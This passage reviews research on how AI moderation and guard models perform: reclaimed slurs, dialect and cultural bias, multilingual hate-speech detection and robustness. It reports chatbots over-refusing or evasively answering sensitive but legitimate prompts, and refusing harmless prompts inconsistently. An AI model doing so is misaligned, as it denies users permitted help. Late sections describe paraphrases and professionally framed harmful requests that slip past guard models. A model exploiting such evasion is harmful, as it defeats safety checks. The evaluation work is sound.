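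Perspective gives a post the same score whether the user is an outsider or a member of the group the word targets. For the n-word, the average gap between its score and the share of annotators who wanted the post reported was 0.14 for an outsider and 0.42 for a member, so Perspective in effect treated Black users as outsiders. For the b-word, which people of all genders now use casually, the gap was slightly larger for an outsider (0.22) than for a member (0.18).

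Chance and Chang used this corpus to audit four moderation models (LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation), four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and WildChat) and Perspective. At least five annotators from the relevant community had labelled each post. By majority vote, they classed about 59% of the posts as reclaimed and the rest as derogatory.

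The audit measures agreement with the annotators by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two labellers would agree if each kept its own mix of labels but assigned them at random. A system that called every post reclaimed would agree with the annotators on 59% of posts, but its chance agreement would also be 59%, so its kappa would be 0. WildGuard, which was built for chatbot requests, flagged every reclaimed post and about nine in ten of the rest. Its accuracy was therefore 37%, with a chance agreement of about 42% and a kappa of about −0.08.

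Across all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat the 59% accuracy of labelling every use as reclaimed, and only when the prompt included definitions. Training a model for moderation made no consistent difference. ShieldGemma did better than its base model, Gemma 2; LlamaGuard 3 and Llama 3.1 were nearly tied; and WildGuard did worse than WildChat. Agreement was highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word, where every kappa was negative except Llama 3.1's (0.04).

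Chance and Chang conclude that moderation models fail Black users most. The flagging of reclaimed uses supports their concern, but the kappa values for the n-word are weak evidence because the annotators barely agreed with each other. Chance and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but allows for several raters. On whether a post used the word in a reclaimed way at all, alpha was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word. If annotators agree no more often than they would by chance, their majority vote is a poor guide to whether a post is reclaimed, and even an excellent model would score a kappa near 0 against it.

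The models also had less information than the annotators, who were asked to suppose that the author belonged to the group. The basic prompt said nothing about the author, which may explain some of the disagreement. A second prompt told the models to assume that the author was a member and also defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory". With this prompt, F1 rose for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and Omni-Moderation, and fell for Llama 3.1 and WildChat. Chance and Chang treat this as a test of definitions, but because the prompt made both changes at once, the gains may come as much from the information about the author as from the definitions.

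The models were also poor at identifying purpose. They chose correctly among eight categories, including quotation, counter-speech and sarcasm, 23% to 35% of the time. With definitions, accuracy rose to between 30% and 41% for four of the five models that could answer. WildChat's accuracy fell from 28% to 5% because it put everything into three categories.

### Does protecting reclaimed speech cost recall?

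The audit's most direct test of the trade-off used ShieldGemma, whose standard hate speech policy explicitly prohibits racial slurs. When Chance and Chang added a statement to the policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, as intended, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. They conclude that ShieldGemma became more lenient without getting better at distinguishing the two kinds of post, and that it would miss more real abuse.

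The rise in F1 is consistent with that conclusion. The audit treats reclaimed posts as the positives, so a system that labeled every post as reclaimed would have 59% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 0.74, which is higher than ShieldGemma's score after the change.

The unequal falls in probability are better evidence against the paper's interpretation. The average probability fell twice as far for reclaimed posts as for derogatory ones, which widened the gap between the two averages by 0.07. Better discrimination would have this effect, but so could leniency alone, because of how ShieldGemma converts raw scores into probabilities. If the new policy reduced the raw-score lead of "Yes" over "No" by 0.6 for every post, a probability of 0.50 would fall to 0.35, while one of 0.95 would fall only to 0.91. The posts would keep their order, so the ROC curve would not change. If a larger share of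 reclaimed posts than of derogatory ones started in the middle of the range, their average would fall further even though the model had become no better at telling the two kinds apart.

The results for individual slurs support the authors' view. For the n-word, the falls were nearly equal, at 0.15 for reclaimed posts and 0.13 for derogatory ones. For the b-word, the fall was larger for derogatory posts (0.05 against 0.02). The overall difference must therefore come from the f-word, or from different proportions of reclaimed posts among the three slurs. Comparing the ROC curves before and after the change would settle the question.

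The loss of recall may be small in practice. With a threshold of 0.5, a 0.06 drop in score changes the verdict only for derogatory posts that had scored between 0.50 and 0.56. The averages do not show how many posts were in that range, and some posts' scores will have fallen much further than average.

The audit is also small. With 100 posts per slur, a kappa near 0 has a margin of error of about 0.2 either way, so slightly negative values could be due to chance. Chance and colleagues recruited the 21 annotators through networks for AI researchers and do not claim that these annotators represent their communities. Some posts counted as derogatory may be neither reclaimed nor abusive, since the original label was "neither" and annotators found the b-word used for an actual dog. The general-purpose models are about two years old, and newer ones may do better.

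### Cues that stand in for missing context

When the context is missing, a model's judgment of a text depends on features that were associated with abuse in its training data, such as the word "you". Yue and Vance had Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million news comments that already had human labels. Among comments that most raters considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a second-person word and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" instead of "you".

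The researchers then replaced "you" with third-person words throughout a sample of comments. The share that Haiku flagged fell from 28.4% to 19.5% among clearly non-toxic replies deep in a thread, but it also fell from 74.0% to 65.1% among toxic comments that addressed someone. "You" is evidence of an insult, so a filter that ignored it would miss more abuse.

Giving Haiku the previous comment did not solve the problem. Replies deeper in a thread contain "you" more often, so Haiku's labels made toxicity seem to rise with depth, while human labels showed a slight fall. Among replies, the gap between the two trends was 1.29 percentage points per level without the previous comment, 1.59 when Haiku saw it, and 2.05 when the raters saw it too. This is partly because Haiku has a low threshold, flagging 22% of all comments when the raters flagged only 7.6%. But when seven language models each flagged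 only as many comments as the raters did, all of them still flagged non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words at least three times as often as those with none.

The topic of a conversation can have a similar effect, even when the model has to guess it. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) first tested whether offensive words explain over-flagging. In a sample of 30,000 harmless news comments, GPT-4o flagged 49% of those with offensive words and 5.6% of those without. Comments without offensive words still made up 70% of the wrongful flags because they were far more common. All eleven models tested flagged harmless comments more often when the comments contained offensive words, and larger models generally made fewer mistakes.

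The researchers then took short comments without offensive words that GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B had wrongly flagged. They asked each model who had probably written the comments and in what situation. For "Silence would suit you better", GPT-4 Turbo described a participant in a heated online debate. Software measured how close each comment and its imagined situation were to each topic on a list. For each topic, the researchers took the share of cases in which the situation was closer to the topic than the comment was, and subtracted the share in which it was further away. They did the same for comments the model had correctly passed, and compared the two results.

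Debate, conspiracy and politics were the topics most strongly tied to wrongful flags, while race showed little effect. GPT-4 Turbo made fewer wrongful flags than the other two models, but those it made had a stronger link to these topics. The imagined situations are not evidence of how a model reached its verdict, as Wang, Yu and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore tested the effect directly by adding an opening phrase to 5,000 harmless comments:

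| Opening phrase | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A discussion about "something", by "someone" | 0.60% | 0.98% | 5.56% |
| A discussion about the workplace, by a colleague | 0.74% | 1.34% | 5.02% |
| A discussion about politics, by a politician | 0.86% | 1.88% | 6.16% |
| A discussion about politics, by a Democrat | 0.60% | 1.36% | 5.74% |
| A discussion about politics, by a Republican | 0.76% | 2.14% | 6.62% |

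The percentages are the shares of harmless comments that each model flagged. Attributing a comment to a Republican more than doubled GPT-3.5 Turbo's wrongful flags, but the largest increase for any model was only about 1.2 percentage points, so topic associations seem to be a real but minor cause of over-flagging. The phrases change the speaker as well as the topic, and the difference between the Democrat and Republican rows can only come from the speaker.

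Dialect is the oldest documented case of this problem. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The bias came partly from the labels. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect. Older classifiers still have the problem. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that one widely used model gave African American English toxicity scores 1.8 times as high on average as those it gave standard American English.

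Later research has found dialect bias in other parts of AI development. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes evidence that quality and toxicity filters disproportionately remove African American English from training text. In *Rejected Dialects* (2025), Mire, Aysola and colleagues tested reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The models were about 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences for text in African American English, and often scored it lower than equivalent text in mainstream English.

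Newer tests show that dialect can also hide violations. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) used a language model to rewrite 4,616 image-generator prompts in five English dialects, and ran them through text filters. With African American English, one filter's false positive rate rose from 15.6% to 32.4% and its recall rose from 71.6% to 88.1%, much the same effect as lowering its threshold for flagging. OpenAI's moderation service instead missed more violations, with recall falling from 30.0% to 26.9%.

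Unfamiliar spelling does not explain these shifts, because random typos that changed the prompts' embeddings by a similar amount did not have the same effect. When Kim and colleagues retrained the first filter with equal exposure to each dialect, the bias largely disappeared. Only raising the threshold for flagging African American English would reduce wrongful flags but also give its speakers less protection from abuse.

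## Languages and cultures: whose reading counts as correct

In northern Nigeria, *aboki* means "friend", but in the south it can be an insult. Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) encountered the word while collecting abusive tweets in Hausa for *AfriHate*. Most of the tweets their keywords found were harmless, because people in different regions use the same words differently.

A moderation system might misjudge a tweet containing *aboki* because it has learned little Hausa. Better training can fix that kind of error. But even if a system distinguishes both meanings of the word, northern and southern readers may disagree about whether a particular tweet is hateful. In that case no single label is correct, and the system's measured recall depends on whose labels the tester uses.

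### One set of verdicts, two answer keys

Suppose a system judges 1,000 posts and flags 200 of them. Annotators in country A and annotators in country B each call 200 of the 1,000 posts hateful, but only 120 posts are on both lists.

| Annotators' reading | Posts | Posts the system flags |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful in both countries | 120 | 110 |
| Hateful only in A | 80 | 60 |
| Hateful only in B | 80 | 20 |
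| Hateful in neither | 720 | 10 |

The same 200 flags then earn two different sets of scores:

| | Scored by A's labels | Scored by B's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 170 of 200 | 130 of 200 |
| Recall | 85% | 65% |
| Precision | 85% | 65% |
| False positive rate | 3.8% | 8.8% |

Retraining the system to suit B would probably lower its scores in A. Some of this conflict is unavoidable if each post gets one verdict everywhere, because any verdict on one of the 160 disputed posts is an error in one country or the other. If two countries agree on a share *a* of posts, a system's accuracy, averaged over the two, can be at most (1 + a) / 2. Here *a* is 84%, so the limit is 92%. A platform can exceed this limit only by giving the same post different verdicts in different countries.

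### English posts read in five countries

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, measured this kind of disagreement within one language. They took 980 posts from an existing, mostly American dataset and added 600 Reddit and YouTube comments, found by searching for terms that people in Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa had suggested. Five annotators in each of those countries and five in the United States then labelled every post as hateful or not, and the majority decided each country's label.

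All five countries agreed on 56.2% of the posts, and four of the five agreed on another 25.5%. That leaves 18.3% on which they split three to two. The best single verdict on any post is the one most countries share, so the highest possible average accuracy is

0.562 + 0.8 × 0.255 + 0.6 × 0.183 = 87.6%

GPT-4's accuracy averaged 78.2%. Of its 21.8 percentage points of error, 12.4 were unavoidable for any system that gives one verdict per post, and the other 9.4 came from GPT-4's own mistakes.

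Much of this disagreement, however, comes from differences between individuals rather than cultures. With only five annotators per country, one person's unusual judgment can tip the majority. When Lee and colleagues randomly formed five-person groups regardless of nationality, two groups agreed on about 81% of posts. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% on average, ranging from 83.7% for Australia and Britain to 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa. Nationality seems to account for about two percentage points of disagreement on average, and seven for the pair that agreed least.

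Some disagreement also comes from annotators' lack of local knowledge. One post was a racist joke about trees in Harlem, a historically Black neighbourhood of New York. Annotators in four countries called it hateful, but the South Africans did not, quite possibly because the joke makes no sense to someone who doesn't know who lives there. It would be odd to count the South African label as an equally valid reading.

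Local knowledge is not always enough to decide whether a comment is hateful. Australians and Britons called a Singaporean comment about the "holier than thou" attitude of Malays hateful, but Singaporeans did not. Singaporeans presumably understood the comment best, but Malays are a minority in Singapore, so a national majority vote can hide what Malays think. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study differences between ethnic groups within a country.

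GPT-4 agreed with American labels on 80.6% of posts and with Singaporean labels on 74.7%. Singaporean annotators agreed with each other less than Americans did, but this does not seem to fully explain the gap. On posts where all five annotators from a country agreed, GPT-4 matched 95.3% of the American labels and 87.1% of the Singaporean ones.

The older GPT-3.5 had no such gap in the Americans' favour. GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on every country's labels, but it gained 10.0 points on American labels and 2.7 points on Singaporean ones, which created an inequality.

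Naming a country in the prompt changed between 6.5% and 8% of the verdicts but did not bring them closer to that country's labels. Asking GPT-4 whether a post was hateful "in Singapore" slightly lowered its accuracy on Singaporean labels, to 73.3%. The models tested are long out of date, and newer ones may make better use of such a prompt. A policy that explains local terms and targets would also give a model more information than a country's name.

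### Languages that detectors know badly

To compare languages fairly, researchers need a representative sample of posts rather than a collection rich in abuse. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) contains 240,000 tweets drawn at random from everything posted on Twitter over 24 hours in September 2022. There are 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and each of four countries where English dominates on the site. Three trained annotators labelled every tweet.

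The measure was average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking of tweets scores 100%, and a random one scores about the percentage of tweets that are hate speech. Across models and languages, average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. It fell partly because hate speech made up only 0.7% of the random tweets on average. The best models averaged 23.1% for the five European languages and 9.3% for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish.

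In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) enlarged the sample to 540,000 tweets from the same day and applied Twitter's own policy on hateful conduct. Perspective's score for attacks on identity gave the best available ranking in all eight languages. The table's last column divides average precision by prevalence to correct roughly for how rare hate speech is in each language.

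| Language | Hateful tweets in a random 30,000 | Average precision | Multiple of chance (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 31% | 50 |
| Spanish | 97 | 28% | 85 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 21% | 200 |
| German | 74 | 12% | 50 |
| English | 58 | 11% | 55 |
| Arabic | 76 | 8% | 30 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 8% | 65 |
| Turkish | 151 | 2% | 4 |

Indonesian has low average precision mostly because hateful tweets in it are rare. Relative to chance, Perspective did about as well in Indonesian as in English. It did fail in Turkish, which it did not officially support, and its performance in Arabic was in between. The counts of hateful tweets are small, so only large differences mean much. Scores in English are no better than in German or French, although researchers have built far more datasets and models for English, so a shortage of training data can't fully explain low scores.

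Tonneau and colleagues also ran GPT-5.1 with a definition of hate speech in its prompt. It had high recall but very low precision, which is hard to avoid when, on average across the eight languages, only 0.29% of tweets are hateful.

Low precision can also lead to unequal protection when people review what the software finds. Tonneau and colleagues simulated reviewers working down a list of tweets ranked by predicted hatefulness and early engagement. With the number of moderators the company reported in 2023, this would have prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. English, French and German speakers would have got meaningful protection, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese speakers would have got almost none. Detection was better in Spanish and Portuguese than in English, so the likely cause for those two languages is too few reviewers for the volume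 of tweets. Arabic also had weak detection, and would have needed at least ten times as many moderators as German for similar results.

The two Twitter studies also show that the measured rate of hate speech depends on how it is defined. *HateDay* put the share of hateful German tweets at 1.0%, and the later study put it at about 0.25% for the same day. The estimates probably differ because *HateDay* counted attacks on political groups, which made up as much as 66% of German hate speech, and the later study did not. A system that ignored insults to Green Party supporters would therefore have poor recall under *HateDay*'s labels but lose no recall under the later study's labels.

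Detailed guidelines can reduce disagreement between annotators. In *HateDay*, annotators practised on sets of 100 posts until they reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.7, whereas alpha within each country in Lee and colleagues' study was between 0.34 and 0.46. Agreement on the real tweets in the 2026 study was still only moderate, with a kappa of 0.50. Even with guidelines, the choice between readings is not neutral, because whoever writes the guidelines makes it.

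### Chatbots that answer differently by language and place

In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues studied how chatbots moderate their own answers. They wrote 1,118 sensitive questions and statements about politics, religion, sexuality, hate speech and other dangerous subjects, and translated them into 13 languages. They put a selection to 15 models, reaching the online ones through connections in 12 countries, and collected more than 700,000 replies. Software sorted the replies into "hard" moderation (outright refusals), "soft" moderation (evasive, incomplete or heavily qualified answers) and normal answers.

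| Language of the prompt | Hard moderation | Soft moderation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 8.9% | 24.9% | 33.8% |
| German | 13.3% | 14.3% | 27.6% |

The paper's abstract contrasts the soft rates for Zulu and German, which differ by 10.6 points. But German had the highest rate of outright refusal of any language, so the totals differ by only 6.2 points. Portuguese had the lowest total, at 22.4%.

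Lipphardt and colleagues suspect that models have been trained on little Zulu and default to a cautious answer when uncertain. They also suggest that software that splits long Zulu words into pieces may produce fragments resembling forbidden words. They did not test either explanation. The rates also don't show which language gets better treatment, because every prompt was supposed to be sensitive and nobody labelled which ones a chatbot ought to refuse. The definition of soft moderation is broad enough to include a reply that disagrees with the claim that gay people are a burden on society, and many users would consider that reply a good answer.

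Connections from Russia had the highest overall moderation rate, 33.0% against an average of 29.8%. But this may reflect which models were available in Russia rather than how any of them responds to users there. Only three of the eight online models were available. They included Claude 3.5 Haiku, which moderated more than any other model in the study, but not GPT-4.1, which moderated least, or OpenAI's other models.

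Comparisons within a single model avoid this problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated over 50% of its replies to prompts about German politics when the connection came from India, about 35% when it came from Germany and about 29% when it came from Brazil. The researchers drew some of the prompts at random, so the prompts may have differed between countries, and they did not repeat prompts to measure how much a model's answers vary by chance. Still, the gap between India and Brazil is large.

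The choice of model mattered more than location. On prompts about religion in China, DeepSeek's online service moderated 41.4% of its replies, while GPT-4o-mini moderated 1.7%. These rates reflect each developer's decisions about what its model should avoid, not simply mistakes in understanding Chinese. Users who switch chatbots are therefore subject to a different developer's norms.

### Training on local examples

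The obvious remedy for a model that handles a language poorly is to train it on examples from people who speak that language. Translating English examples is cheaper, but a translated American dataset would not teach a model about *aboki*.

Muhammad and colleagues built such training data for 15 African languages. They asked native speakers for hateful, abusive or controversial terms, and social media influencers passed the request on to their followers. The researchers then searched Twitter using these terms, along with locations, hashtags and account names. For languages where a trial batch contained too little abuse, annotators first picked out tweets that seemed likely to be hateful or abusive. Usually three or four native speakers then labelled each tweet as hateful, abusive or neutral, and the majority decided. For hateful tweets, they also recorded the target, such as an ethnic or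 religious group.

The researchers used the labelled tweets to fine-tune small language models that already had some exposure to African languages. They trained a separate version for each language and another on all 15 together. They also prompted GPT-4o with definitions of the three labels. GPT-4o had an average F1 of 63% without examples and 72% with 20 examples, while the best single-language models averaged 76% and the jointly trained model 78%. The difference was much larger in Hausa, where GPT-4o scored 58% even with 20 examples and the jointly trained model scored 82%.

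Joint training raised F1 in 12 of the 15 languages. Algerian Arabic, which had the smallest training set, gained the most, from 54% to 63%. F1 fell in Hausa, Swahili and Kinyarwanda, but by no more than 0.6 points in any of them.

These averages can hide larger losses on the label that matters most. In a single training run, F1 for hateful tweets rose from 69% to 80% in Zulu and fell from 80% to 73% in Hausa. The Hausa data contain only 343 hateful tweets, most of them used for training, so the size of that fall is uncertain. But the fall shows why an operator should check each language and each type of violation before replacing several local models with a shared one. The study did not test whether training on African languages affected accuracy in English.

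Local training did not always beat the general model. The Yoruba data had only 150 hateful tweets, and the jointly trained model's F1 for that label was 12%, compared with 53% for GPT-4o with 20 examples. GPT-4o is now old, so current general models may have narrowed the gap in other languages. All these scores would be lower on a real feed, because the researchers deliberately searched for abuse. They advise against using models trained on their data to remove posts automatically, and want native or near-native speakers to check the verdicts.

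### Retrieving a community's own explanations

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and gives it relevant material to read with each post. In *Mod-Guide*, Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) built such a system with Bangladesh's largest religious minority, Hindus, and its largest Indigenous minority, the Chakma. The system targets what they call insensitive speech, which dismisses or misrepresents a group's culture without being openly hateful.

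For a month, 11 Hindus and 11 Chakma shared posts that had offended them in private Facebook and WhatsApp groups, and explained why. They drew on scripture, human rights documents and their own experience. This produced 132 examples, 53 from the Hindu group and 79 from the Chakma group. The system uses them as follows:

1. Software cuts the examples and explanations into short pieces, converts each into an embedding and stores it.
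2. When someone submits a post, GPT-4 writes a short search query about it.
3. The software finds the two stored pieces whose embeddings are closest to the query.
4. GPT-4 reads the post together with these pieces and an instruction to act as a teacher, mediator, judge, community representative or protector of minorities.
5. It writes feedback in Bengali on whether the post could hurt or offend and, in most of these roles, how the author might reword it.

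One of the posts mocked people who want the army to leave the Chittagong Hill Tracts, where many Indigenous people live, telling them "you don't even know that you don't know much". GPT-4 on its own did not flag anything in it as hurtful or insensitive. With the retrieved material, it flagged the post as potentially dismissive and suggested an invitation to talk. An expert from the Indigenous community considered the second answer more accurate. In another case, both versions flagged a demeaning term for ethnic minorities but missed a vulgar insult to Indigenous women in the same post.

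Retrieval has practical advantages over retraining. A community can add or correct an explanation at any time, and a reviewer can look up which explanation the model used and see whose reading the system has adopted.

There is little evidence that retrieval works. Das and colleagues found that it changed GPT-4's answers, but this doesn't show that it improved them. Two experts checked the accuracy of answers about ten posts. Fifteen people chose the most useful of the five roles, and their choices differed by ethnicity but not by religion, but this result doesn't test retrieval. Most importantly, the test posts came from the same collection the system searches, so it could find an explanation of the very post it was judging, which it could not do with a new post.

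They also did not measure recall, false positives or the effect on other communities. Community members had chosen every test post because it offended them, so a system that flagged everything would have done well. The system they tested could wrongly flag a considerable amount of other speech. In one stored example, a Muslim writes that his faith does not allow him to guard Hindu idols, then offers to help break them. The offer threatens Hindu property, but the statement of belief is ordinary religious speech. A system that retrieves this example whenever someone mentions idols might flag both kinds of statement.

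Hindus also disagree with each other about idols. The Hindu expert said that some schools of Hinduism reject them in worship, but he still thought it insensitive for an outsider to tell Hindus to reject them. Whether a post is insensitive can therefore depend on who wrote it, as with reclaimed slurs, and *Mod-Guide* receives only the text.

A better test would use new posts, including harmless discussions of idols and of the army in the hills, and have Hindus, Chakma and Bengali Muslims label them separately. Comparing recall and the false positive rate for each group's labels, with and without retrieval, would show whether the system now detects offence that GPT-4 used to miss or only flags more posts about certain subjects.

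## Robustness: recognising the same violation in other words

To define robustness formally, write f(x) for a moderation system's verdict on a text x, and M(x) for the set of all texts that mean the same as x. Robustness then requires

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in M(x)

If x is the insult "You're an idiot and nobody wants you here", the respelled version belongs in M(x). The victim's complaint does not, because it reports abuse instead of delivering it. Since the definition does not require correct verdicts, a system that flags every post or no posts is perfectly robust. A robustness figure therefore means little without an accuracy figure.

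Nobody can list every text in M(x), so testers produce a few versions of each item. They can then report recall on the reworded violations, the share of versions on which the verdict changes, or the worst case, the share of violations caught in every version. Suppose a tester writes ten new versions of each of 100 violations. System A misses 10 violations in every wording and always catches the other 90. System B catches all 100 originals but misses one new version of each.

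| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on the originals | 90% | 100% |
| Recall on the new versions | 90% | 90% |
| New versions that change the verdict | 0% | 10% |
| Violations caught in every version | 90% | 0% |

Both systems have the same recall on reworded items, but anyone who tried all ten versions of each violation would get every violation past system B.

### Checking that the meaning stayed the same

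If a rewording changes the meaning, a different verdict may be correct, and counting it as a failure makes the system look worse than it is. People can check whether each version keeps the original meaning, but that is slow, so most studies use software instead.

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) had a small language model reword chatbots' responses and then judge whether each new version kept the meaning. They tested the model's judgments on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. Of the pairs the model accepted as equivalent, only 64% had a human rating of at least 4. Accepting only its most confident answers raised that share to 92%, but the model then identified only 6.5% of the similar pairs.

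The judge probably did better in the study than on the test pairs, because only a quarter of those pairs were similar, whereas most rewordings produced on request presumably keep the meaning. The paper's error counts imply that the judge accepted 57% of similar pairs and 10% of the others. If 80% of the rewordings kept the meaning, so would about 96% of those the judge accepted. Even then, about a third of sets of ten accepted versions would contain at least one that changed the meaning, which is enough to make a worst-case measure unreliable.

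Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, used a looser check, keeping a rewording if its embedding had a similarity of at least 0.60 to the original's, on a scale where 1 is identical. A sentence and its negation can pass such a check because they share a topic and most of their words.

### How often paraphrases change the verdict

Pinneri and Louizos ran six guard models on the original responses and their paraphrases. Each model gave a safety score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold. The table shows how often at least one paraphrase changed the verdict, grouped by the model's score for the original response. The results are for the models as released, before the researchers trained them to be more consistent.

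| Guard model | Original clearly unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Original ambiguous | Original clearly safe (0.75 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 3, 8B | 50% | 83% | 0.25% |
| LlamaGuard 3, 1B | 75% | 77% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60% | 24% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 36% | 49% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 39% | 50% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53% | 51% | 0.49% |

The groups are based on the model's own scores, not on human labels, so some of the "clearly unsafe" responses must have been harmless ones that the model flagged by mistake. When a paraphrase changed the verdict on one of these, it corrected the error. The first column may therefore overstate how often rewording gets a clearly unsafe response through. The groups also seem to be small, since several of the percentages are what a handful of responses would produce (the 36% is 35.71% before rounding, which is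 5 out of 14).

The low figures for clearly safe responses hold only for ordinary paraphrases. When the researchers rewrote responses in four unusual styles, at least one version changed the verdict for 6% to 49% of clearly safe responses, depending on the model. Poor robustness can therefore cause wrongful flags as well as misses, and people who write in an unusual way would presumably be wrongly flagged more often.

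An overall error rate does not show whether a model treats different wordings of the same request consistently. Anonto and colleagues collected about 10,000 harmless prompts, made by rewording 2,000 originals up to five times each, and recorded which ones chatbots refused to answer. Mistral 7B refused 4.65% and Qwen 3 8B 4.66%. With six wordings per request, a model could reach 4.65% by refusing every wording of 4.65% of the requests, or by refusing only one wording of 28% of them.

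The researchers' own measure is less direct than counting the requests that got both answers. It compares each refused prompt with the five most similar accepted prompts and scores how differently the model processed them. By this measure, 41% of Mistral's refusals were severely inconsistent, against 0.4% of Qwen's. But the average scores were much closer, at 0.74 for Mistral and 0.67 for Qwen, and the cut-off for "severe" was 0.75, just above Mistral's average. The gap between the models is probably real but far smaller than it looks from the percentages.

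### Functional tests for hate speech

A robust system should ignore rewording that keeps the meaning but react to small edits that change it. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck* to test for both. They borrowed the functional test from software engineering, which checks one ability at a time on cases with known answers. They chose what to test partly based on interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate.

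Eighteen of the 29 tests contain hateful posts. Each of these tests covers a different way of expressing hate, and five of them cover altered spellings. The other 11 contain harmless posts, which the researchers made by changing a hateful post as little as possible, for example from "I hate immigrants" to "I love immigrants". Most of the 3,728 posts come from templates with a gap for the name of a group, so the same sentence appears with seven different groups.

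In the original results, Perspective caught more than 95% of openly stated hatred and threats, and between 68% and 89% of hateful posts with altered spellings. It did far worse when an edit made a hateful post harmless, correctly classifying only 4% of posts that negated a hateful statement and 16% of posts that quoted hate to denounce it.

Smaller open language models later showed a similar pattern. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports average error rates for three of them:

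| Model | Hateful posts missed, one kind of altered spelling | Harmless posts flagged, quoting hate to denounce it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 6% | 94% |
| Flan-T5 | 22% | 85% |
| Mistral | 27% | 77% |

Llama-3 looks the most robust of the three on the spelling test alone, but it also flagged the most counter-speech, so its result may reflect a greater tendency to flag anything that resembles hate. A model with that tendency would score well on a test containing only reworded violations.

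*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages, and *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) added Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. The best model in the newer study, OpenAI's o3, had F1 scores from 80% in Thai to 89% in Indonesian. Before fine-tuning, models handled open threats and slurs well but struggled with negated hate and counter-speech. The suites for these four languages leave out altered spellings, which simplified translation but removed much of the test of robustness.

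Current models have nearly solved the English version. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four of them in September 2026. All four scored above 95% in balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless posts left alone. MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the lowest scorer, correctly classified 84% of the posts that quoted hate to denounce it, compared with 16% for Perspective on the same test.

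A model with high average accuracy can still give inconsistent verdicts. Wang and Song compared verdicts on the same hateful sentence when only the group named in it changed. The policy protects all seven groups, so the verdict should not change, but it did for 10.5% of the sentences with Hy4 Preview and 6.2% with DeepSeek Flash. The figures for the other two models were 2.2% and 0.9%. Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about the other groups, and often described them as expressing personal dislike. Adding a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic reduced the gap only to 6.7 points, a change small enough to be due to chance.

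HateCheck has also been public for almost six years, so its posts may be in the training data of current models. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) tested GPT-6 Sol and Jev, a much cheaper model, on HateCheck and on posts that annotators had written over four rounds to fool hate speech classifiers. GPT-6 Sol's macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless posts) was 97.6% on HateCheck and 89.7% on the other set. Jev scored 96.0% and 82.6%.

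The two sets define hate somewhat differently, so robustness may not explain the whole gap. The second set is also public and was written to fool much older classifiers, so GPT-6 Sol's 89.7% is a poor guide to how the model would do against people trying to evade it.

### From familiar prompts to new ones

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, 935 harmful and 510 harmless. To compare the models on familiar and new material, he took 1,300 prompts from public collections and wrote the other 145 himself, mostly by placing a harmful request in a plausible professional setting. The table covers the nine models with separate figures for the public and the new prompts. The tenth, a community version of LlamaGuard, caught only 4.5% of all harmful prompts.

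| Guard model | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts not passed | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 82.0% | 8.8% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 78.0% | 8.2% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, 8B | 77.1% | 12.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| LlamaGuard 3, 1B | 57.6% | 35.9% | 60.9% | 51.0% |
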